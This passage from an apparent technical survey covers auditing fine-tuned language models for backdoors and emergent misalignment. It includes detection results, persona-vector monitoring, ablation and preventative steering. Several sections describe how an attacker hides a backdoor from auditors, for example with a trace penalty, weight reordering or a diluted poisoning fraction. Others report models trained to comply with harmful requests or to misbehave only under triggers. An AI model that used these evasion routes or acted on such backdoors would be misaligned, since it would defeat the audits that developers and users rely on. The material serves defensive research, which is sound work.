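| A fixed string | Brings up whales | 131 → 13,983 | 2 → 368 | 1 → 1 |
| A rare word | Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 1,540 → 1,353 | 3,731 → 1,294 | 7 → 4 |
| A rare word | Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | 6,568 → 3,527 | 23,906 → 15,162 | 1 → 3 |
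| Classical music | Brings up whales | 61 → 2,012 | 40 → 2,694 | 4 → 3 |
| Elon Musk | Criticises him | 2,209 → 2,864 | 2,126 → 4,491 | 20 → 1 |

The model that brings up whales after a fixed string never mentioned them in its answers to ordinary prompts. Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first on ordinary text, because training had made whale words slightly more likely everywhere. The penalty removed this side effect, and the whale word fell below 8,000th place. The backdoor with the classical-music trigger worked as well with the penalty as without it.

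Petrowitsch and colleagues report the ranks of words rather than the lengths of the shifts, so the average shift may have become short, or it may have stayed long but stopped pointing towards the revealing words. They also note that this attacker knows which words the auditor will look for, so other words related to the behaviour might still show up.

The average shift did badly on harmful compliance and criticism of Musk even without the penalty. Neither behaviour has one characteristic word, so both are harder to find by ranking words. The trigger is also too rare to contribute much to the average. If it appears among the first five tokens of one web text in 10,000 and causes a shift of length 1 there, it adds only 0.0001 to the average. A part of the shift that has length 1 on every text but varies between texts would leave noise of about 0.01 after averaging over the 10,000 texts.

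The weight difference is the same whether or not the input text activates the change. Reading it with the J++-lens put a revealing word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 cases. To check whether such results were specific to backdoors, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. Most controls produced no false alarm. However, the control for the LoRA that complies with harmful requests ranked refusal words as high as the backdoored model did, so the method had detected a change in how the model refuses rather than the backdoor.

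An attacker can also hide from the weight comparison by reordering and rescaling each layer's intermediate values, along with the matrices that produce and use them. This changes the weights but not the model's output, and it moved the whale word from first place to 101st. Training only the matrices that read from the residual stream moved it to 261st. The average shift and Diff Mining still worked in both cases. Because reordering preserves the model's output, applying it to a backdoor trained with the penalty should hide the backdoor from every method in the table and from Diff Mining.

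The matrices that read from the stream can help find the trigger itself. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked words by how strongly their activations match the directions these matrices had learned to respond to. A trigger word ranked first or second for harmful compliance, classical music and Musk. For the two fixed strings, it ranked 811th and 112th, below words such as "hate" and "whale". The three easier triggers also ranked high in the control models, so an auditor would need to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and see whether the behaviour changes.

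In all these backdoors, triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. An attacker could hide far fewer in a large, otherwise legitimate fine-tune, and the strongest directions in the weight difference might then reflect only the legitimate data.

### Monitoring a known trait

An auditor who already knows which trait to look for can test for it without decoding anything, by computing a contrast vector for the trait in the original model and measuring how far fine-tuning moves the average activation along it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed this method in 2025. They call the vectors persona vectors and use them to monitor and predict changes in a model's character. A plain-language description of the trait is enough to generate the examples for such a vector, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

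In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how well a persona vector for "evil" predicts emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and recorded activations on 115 neutral prompts every ten training steps. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of the model's scored answers to a separate set of questions were misaligned. For each model, they used four training datasets to fit a formula that predicts this rate from how far the activations had moved along the vector, then tested the formula on three other datasets.

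They compared the persona vector with several other measures, including their own set of seven contrast vectors for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking:

| Measure | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along the "evil" vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Movement along seven trait vectors | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Length of the average shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
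| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The persona vector missed few dangerous checkpoints but flagged a quarter of the safe ones. The seven vectors did better partly because they were used with a flexible method that can pick out particular combinations of traits, while the persona vector's formula was linear. With a linear formula, the seven vectors missed 16.6% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of the safe ones.

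False alarms are likely because harmless training can move a model in much the same direction as harmful training. In Llama and Gemma, training on mathematics and training on bad medical advice caused shifts that differed in size but had almost the same proportions along the seven traits. Size isn't always enough to tell harmful training from harmless training either, since training Llama on harmless sports advice moved it 72% as far as training on dangerous advice for the same prompts. A developer who uses a persona vector should therefore compare a model's shift with the shifts caused by harmless fine-tuning, as well as with zero.

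The monitor with seven vectors gave little advance warning. In 24 training runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behavioural test in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. It was also much less reliable outside the conditions Nghiem and colleagues had fitted it under. When they applied it to full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint until they refitted it with data from that model. It also failed when the starting model was already misaligned. They didn't test it on deliberately hidden backdoors.

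Researchers can identify a trait without contrasting examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. One feature, which they call a toxic persona, can predict whether a model will show emergent misalignment.

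### Access and negative results

None of these methods requires the model's fine-tuning data, but all of them require more than the ability to chat with the model.

| Method | From the fine-tuned model | From the original model | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | Activations | Activations | Unrelated text |
| Diff Mining | Scores for all next tokens | Scores for all next tokens, with the same tokenizer | Unrelated text |
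| Verbal descriptions of shifts | Activations | Activations | A pair of networks trained on the original model |
| Weight difference | Weights | Weights | For the J++-lens, a lens fitted to the original model |
| Trait monitoring | Activations during training | Activations before training | Other fine-tunes with measured behaviour |

Reading a model's activations usually requires access to its weights. An outside auditor can therefore use most of these methods on open-weight models, but needs the developer's cooperation to use them on other models. Diff Mining needs less access, but a service that reveals only the few most likely tokens would not provide enough.

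If the Activation Difference Lens finds nothing, this shows only that the decoder couldn't turn the average shift on that text into informative words. The model may still have a backdoor, or false beliefs it learned from mixed data. Fine-tuning may also have added a fixed vector that doesn't decode into words. A positive result doesn't show that adding the average shift would reproduce the fine-tune.

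A negative result is more reassuring when the method rarely misses the kind of training in question. Suppose one in ten models has had hidden training and the method never raises a false alarm. If it misses 9% of cases, as the agent did with the narrow test models, a negative result lowers the probability of hidden training from 10% to 1%. If it misses 90%, the probability falls only to 9%. When the training data contained equal amounts of web text and false-fact documents, the agent's miss rate was closer to 90% than to 9%.

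The auditor could estimate the relevant miss rate by planting known behaviours in copies of the original model. The copies should be trained on a similar mixture of data and with the same training method as the suspect model, and some should be trained with a penalty for leaving a trace. If the detection method misses most of the planted behaviours, a negative result on the suspect model means little. The estimate still wouldn't cover ways of hiding a behaviour that the auditor hasn't thought of.

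## Reversing fine-tuned behaviour with vectors

An auditor who has found a direction *v* behind a harmful behaviour can try to remove that direction from the fine-tuned model's activations by subtraction or ablation. Subtraction changes every activation *h* to *h* − α*v*, while ablation changes it to *h* − (*û* · *h*)*û*, where *û* is *v* scaled to length one. As in the Tuesday example, only ablation adjusts the amount removed to how much of the direction is present.

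Subtracting the vector (2, 0) from the activation (3, 4) gives (1, 4), while ablating the first axis, which sets that coordinate to zero, gives (0, 4). If the activation is (0.5, 4), the same subtraction overshoots to (−1.5, 4), but ablation still gives (0, 4). Ablation therefore works better when the size of the unwanted shift varies between inputs.

But ablation doesn't restore the original model. Suppose the base model's activation was (1, 4) and fine-tuning added (2, 0). Subtracting (2, 0) restores (1, 4), whereas ablating the first component leaves (0, 4), which also removes the original 1 that the model may have been using. A third option is to set the component to its value in the base model on the same text, as Minder and colleagues did when they measured how average shifts affect the loss. This keeps the 1 but requires running both models.

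Adding a vector to the base model tests whether the vector can produce a behaviour, while ablating it from the fine-tuned model tests whether the behaviour depends on it. A change can be enough to produce an effect without being needed for it, as the redundant weight updates in CLIP showed. But if a behaviour needs two directions at once, ablating either one stops it, while adding only one to a model that has neither doesn't produce it.

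Drake and Eberstadt found a vector that induced misalignment when added but did not reduce it when ablated. They built this persona vector from the original Qwen 2.5 32B chat model, without using any misaligned fine-tune. Adding it to three different models produced more misaligned answers than adding a random vector. They then ablated it from a version of Qwen fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers about 21% of the time before ablation. In the layers where ablating the vector worked best, the rate was 27.3%, compared with 10.1% when they ablated a direction taken from the fine-tuned model itself. The ablation test was weak, though, because those layers were at the very end of the network and ablating the vector at every layer made the output incoherent.

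### Removing emergent misalignment

Ablation was more successful in Qwen 2.5 14B fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The ablated directions were again contrast vectors from a misaligned model. The table compares these results with those of Drake and Eberstadt, who updated all the weights of the 32B model.

| Fine-tuned model | What the researchers ablated | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
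| 14B, medical advice, nine rank-1 LoRAs | Its own directions, one per layer | 11.25% | 0% |
| 14B, medical advice, nine rank-1 LoRAs | A single direction of its own | 11.25% | 1% |
| 14B, extreme-sports advice, LoRAs on every matrix | A direction from the medical model | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| 32B, medical advice, full fine-tuning | Its own direction, in one band of layers | 21.4% | 9.8% |
| 32B, medical advice, full fine-tuning | Its own direction, at all layers | 21.4% | 3.1% |

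Ablating a random direction in the 32B model left the rate near 22%, so the reduction was specific to the model's own direction.

Successful ablation doesn't show that fine-tuning added the ablated vector. In the 14B group's version with a single rank-1 LoRA, removing the contrast direction from the LoRA's column reduced misalignment by only 30%, while ablating the same direction from the whole residual stream at the LoRA's layer reduced it by 76%. Training had changed nothing before that layer, so anything else the ablation removed there came from the original model's processing of the text. Much of the 76% reduction therefore seems to come from removing something fine-tuning hadn't added.

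Ablating the direction at every layer of this model reduced misalignment by 98%, which suggests that later layers can partly restore what an ablation at one layer removes. This may also explain much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies. In the 32B model, ablation in one band of layers reduced misalignment by 54%, and ablation at all layers reduced it by 86%, which is close to the 91% that ablating a single direction achieved in the 14B model. However, ablation at all layers also made the 32B model less coherent. Since only coherent answers count as misaligned, some of the fall to 3.1% may reflect incoherent answers.

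The training method is another possible explanation. A rank-1 LoRA can write in only one direction, whereas full fine-tuning can spread a behaviour over many. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the largest components of the medical model's weight change, misalignment returned gradually as they included more components, so no small set of directions was responsible for all of it.

When models were trained on insecure code, misalignment depended on the fine-tuning method. A rank-32 LoRA led to misaligned answers 3.4% of the time and shifted activations towards the misalignment direction. Full fine-tuning on the same code led to misaligned answers 0.3% of the time and shifted activations away from that direction. On a second set of texts, both methods shifted the chat model's activations away from the direction, and full fine-tuning shifted them further.

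Training on bad medical advice, by contrast, produced misaligned answers with either method, 25.1% of the time with a LoRA and 22.1% with full fine-tuning. If ablating the LoRA version's own direction in the same band of layers removed nearly all of its misalignment, that would be good evidence that the training method matters. The two studies also differ in model size, so comparing their published figures can't show whether it does.

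The studies' results also differ on whether a direction from one fine-tune works on another. In the 32B model, ablating a direction learned from insecure code did not remove the misalignment caused by medical advice. In the 14B model, a direction learned from one kind of bad advice did work on another, but two kinds of bad advice are more alike than code and medical advice.

The overlap between related directions may be too small to explain a successful transfer on its own. If two directions have a cosine similarity of *c*, ablating one removes a fraction *c*² of any push along the other. Drake and Eberstadt's directions for financial and sports advice had a cosine similarity of 0.57, so ablating one would remove 32% of a push along the other. The transfer in the 14B model reduced misalignment by 78%, so either its directions were more similar than that or the behaviour largely stops once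 the push falls below some level.

### When the behaviour changes back but the weights don't

A developer can also try to reverse a behaviour by fine-tuning the model again on ordinary data. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested how such training affects an earlier change whose exact form they knew. They built steering edits into the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then trained all the weights further.

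One of the edits amplified a direction for brief answers. In SOLAR 10.7B, the edit shortened the average answer from 126.5 tokens to 72.1, but supervised fine-tuning then reversed this, lengthening the average to 128.2. In the three Llama models, fine-tuning left the answers as short as the edit had made them or shortened them further.

A second edit, which suppressed a behaviour that about 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples happened to demonstrate, lost 69% of its effect on average. In a separate test with reinforcement learning and different data, it lost only 2%. Glass and colleagues think the loss depends on how strongly the training favours the old behaviour, but they did not vary that strength systematically.

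To see whether training had simply undone the edits, they compared the weight changes. Let *E* be the change made by the edit and *U* the change made by later training. The reversed share of the edit is

−⟨*U*, *E*⟩ / ‖*E*‖²,

where ⟨*U*, *E*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If *E* is (1, 0) and *U* is (−0.01, 5), the share is 1%, even though training changed the weights five times as much as the edit did. Across all 20 training runs, the reversed share was never above 0.79%. How far the behaviour returned had no significant correlation with how far the weights regained their original strength along the edited direction.

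An edit can therefore remain in the weights after its effect on behaviour has disappeared, so finding the edit doesn't show that the model still behaves as intended. Similarly, further training after a harmful fine-tune may stop the harmful answers but leave the weight change that caused them. A comparison of weights could then flag a model that no longer gives harmful answers.

It isn't clear how the behaviour came back. The brevity edit scales the component that the edited matrices write along the brevity direction. If the edit doubles that component, later training could halve it by changing the matrices' inputs, which would return the activations to their old values and leave the edit intact. Training may instead have produced long answers through a different mechanism. Steering the retrained models along the original direction would help distinguish these explanations, but Glass and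 colleagues did not try it.

### Adding the unwanted trait during training

*Persona Vectors* also proposes preventative steering, a way to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait. The developer adds the trait's vector while fine-tuning the model and removes it afterwards.

A simple example shows why this can work. Suppose the training data fit best when activations have a component of 3 along the trait's direction, and the base model has a component of 1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights so that they add 2. If the developer instead adds a fixed 2 during training, the weights don't need to change along that direction, and the component returns to 1 once the developer removes the vector. If the developer adds 3, training makes the weights subtract 1, and the component ends at 0, below the base model's 1. The method works this neatly only if fine-tuning would have added a roughly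 constant vector. If the change that best fits the data varies between inputs, a fixed vector can replace only its constant part.

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested preventative steering on Qwen 2.5 7B with training data containing malicious answers. A judge scored the resulting models from 0 to 100 on how evil they were. Preventative steering reduced the score from 34.3 to 1.3 with moderately malicious data, and from 91.7 to 33.3 with extremely malicious data, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, and a vector for sycophancy left 95%, so the protection depended on using the right direction.

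Two of their findings fit the example of adding too much. The training loss pushed activations towards the trait without the vector, but away from the trait when the vector was added. Preventative steering also reduced the trait in a model that already had it. When they continued training such a model on the extremely malicious data, its score ended 61 points lower with the vector than without it. But preventative steering still gave some protection when Grant and colleagues removed this part of the push during training, so the example can't be the whole explanation.

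Steering away from a trait during training should also strengthen it. If the developer in the example subtracts 2, the weights must add 4 to reach the same component of 3, and the component rises to 5 when the subtraction stops. Drake and Eberstadt observed such an effect during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Subtracting the misalignment direction during training raised the rate of misaligned answers from 24.2% to 49.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32B model. Steering with random directions didn't raise the rate.

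Preventative steering can also interfere with what the model is supposed to learn. Grant and colleagues wrote all the malicious answers in capital letters, a harmless habit the model could learn at the same time. Ordinary fine-tuning made 99.4% of the model's output uppercase, compared with 50.8% under preventative steering. Stronger steering prevented nearly all the malice but also blocked the capitals.

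The loss was smaller when the model had to learn facts. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training. Its accuracy on these facts rose from 6% to 93%, but it also hallucinated more often. Preventative steering returned hallucination to its original level and left accuracy at 79%. Steering the model away from hallucination after fine-tuning had the same benefit but reduced accuracy to 37%. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while preventative steering preserved it.

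A stable MMLU score doesn't rule out other side effects. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to sycophancy and hallucination in three models. MMLU never moved by more than 2.1 points as steering strength increased, but compliance with harmful requests changed considerably. Fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B on hallucinated answers had left it complying with 72.3% of the requests in one test. The strongest preventative steering reduced this to 4.4%, while hallucination fell only to 77.3%. That side effect was beneficial, but steering against sycophancy raised the 14B model's compliance with unsafe prompts in another test from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes may be noise.

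### Ablating a concept during training

A developer can instead ablate the unwanted direction during fine-tuning and stop ablating it afterwards. Moving activations along that direction then has no effect on the loss during training, so the gradient does not push them that way. The finished model also still uses the direction as it did before fine-tuning, which permanent ablation would prevent.

Casademunt and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning. They compare a model's activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning and extract the main directions of change. A person or another model reads the texts that most strongly activate each direction and selects the directions that represent the unwanted concept. They then repeat the fine-tuning from the original model with those directions ablated. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method reduced emergent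 misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in a 32B coding version of Qwen and about sixfold in a 24B Mistral model.

Drake and Eberstadt tried a simpler version on the general 32B model. During LoRA training on insecure code, they ablated a single direction computed from misaligned and aligned answers. After training, 2.0% of the model's coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they ablated a random direction instead. The model still learned most of the insecure coding behaviour, since 8.0% of its code was insecure, compared with 10.4% with the random direction.

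They conclude that removing the direction works for training data whose harm is hidden, such as insecure code, but can backfire when the harm is explicit, as in bad medical advice. However, the experiments also differed in method. The one that backfired subtracted a fixed vector during full fine-tuning, while the one that helped ablated a direction during LoRA training. Training can compensate for a subtraction by pushing harder along the same direction, which doesn't work against an ablation. This difference could explain the opposite results. Ablating the direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice would test their conclusion more directly.

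*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) compared preventative steering with concept ablation on nine fine-tunes. Each dataset taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as answering in French and general misalignment, to expose methods that suppress the unwanted trait only by preventing all learning. On average, preventative steering was among the best existing methods, but concept ablation was not. However, Riché and colleagues took the directions to ablate from a LoRA trained separately on the unwanted trait, which isn't how Casademunt and colleagues chose theirs.

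They also replaced the fixed vector of preventative steering with a LoRA trained on the unwanted trait, which they kept frozen during fine-tuning and removed afterwards. In one version, a small trained function adjusted the LoRA's strength for each token. This version retained about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering did and suppressed more of the unwanted one. That would make sense if the push the vector has to replace depends on the input, but the results varied so much between fine-tunes that the advantage is uncertain.

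### What a successful reversal can miss

Researchers usually judge a reversal by the model's answers to a short list of questions, but a model can pass such a test and still misbehave on other prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the system prompt included an instruction to format answers as a Python string, which made the prompts look more like the training data, 25.0% were misaligned.

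The trigger can also be a topic. After training on a set of recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages about being bored on a fishing trip and to none about being bored on a road trip.

Further training on good examples leaves a smaller gap. In their study of the toxic persona feature, Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model's alignment with a few hundred harmless examples. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 examples on a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code. Misalignment fell to about 0.1% on the standard questions, but it was 0.41% with the coding prompt, compared with zero for the original GPT-4o.

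They didn't test steering or ablation, but a reversal with vectors could leave a similar gap. A triggered behaviour may depend on a different direction from the one a researcher computes from answers to ordinary questions, and ablating the computed direction would leave the other in place. Grant and colleagues saw a related effect after preventative steering. Most of the remaining malice disappeared when they tested the model with a different system prompt from the one used in training, so a tester who had used only the new prompt would have concluded that the method worked almost perfectly.

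Rare behaviour is easy to miss even without a trigger. Drake and Eberstadt usually sampled 800 answers per model. If none of 800 independent answers is misaligned, the true rate could still be as high as 0.37%, at 95% confidence. This limit applies only to prompts like the ones tested, so it doesn't rule out misalignment caused by a trigger that none of them contains. A developer who still has the harmful training data should therefore also test the model on prompts that resemble it.
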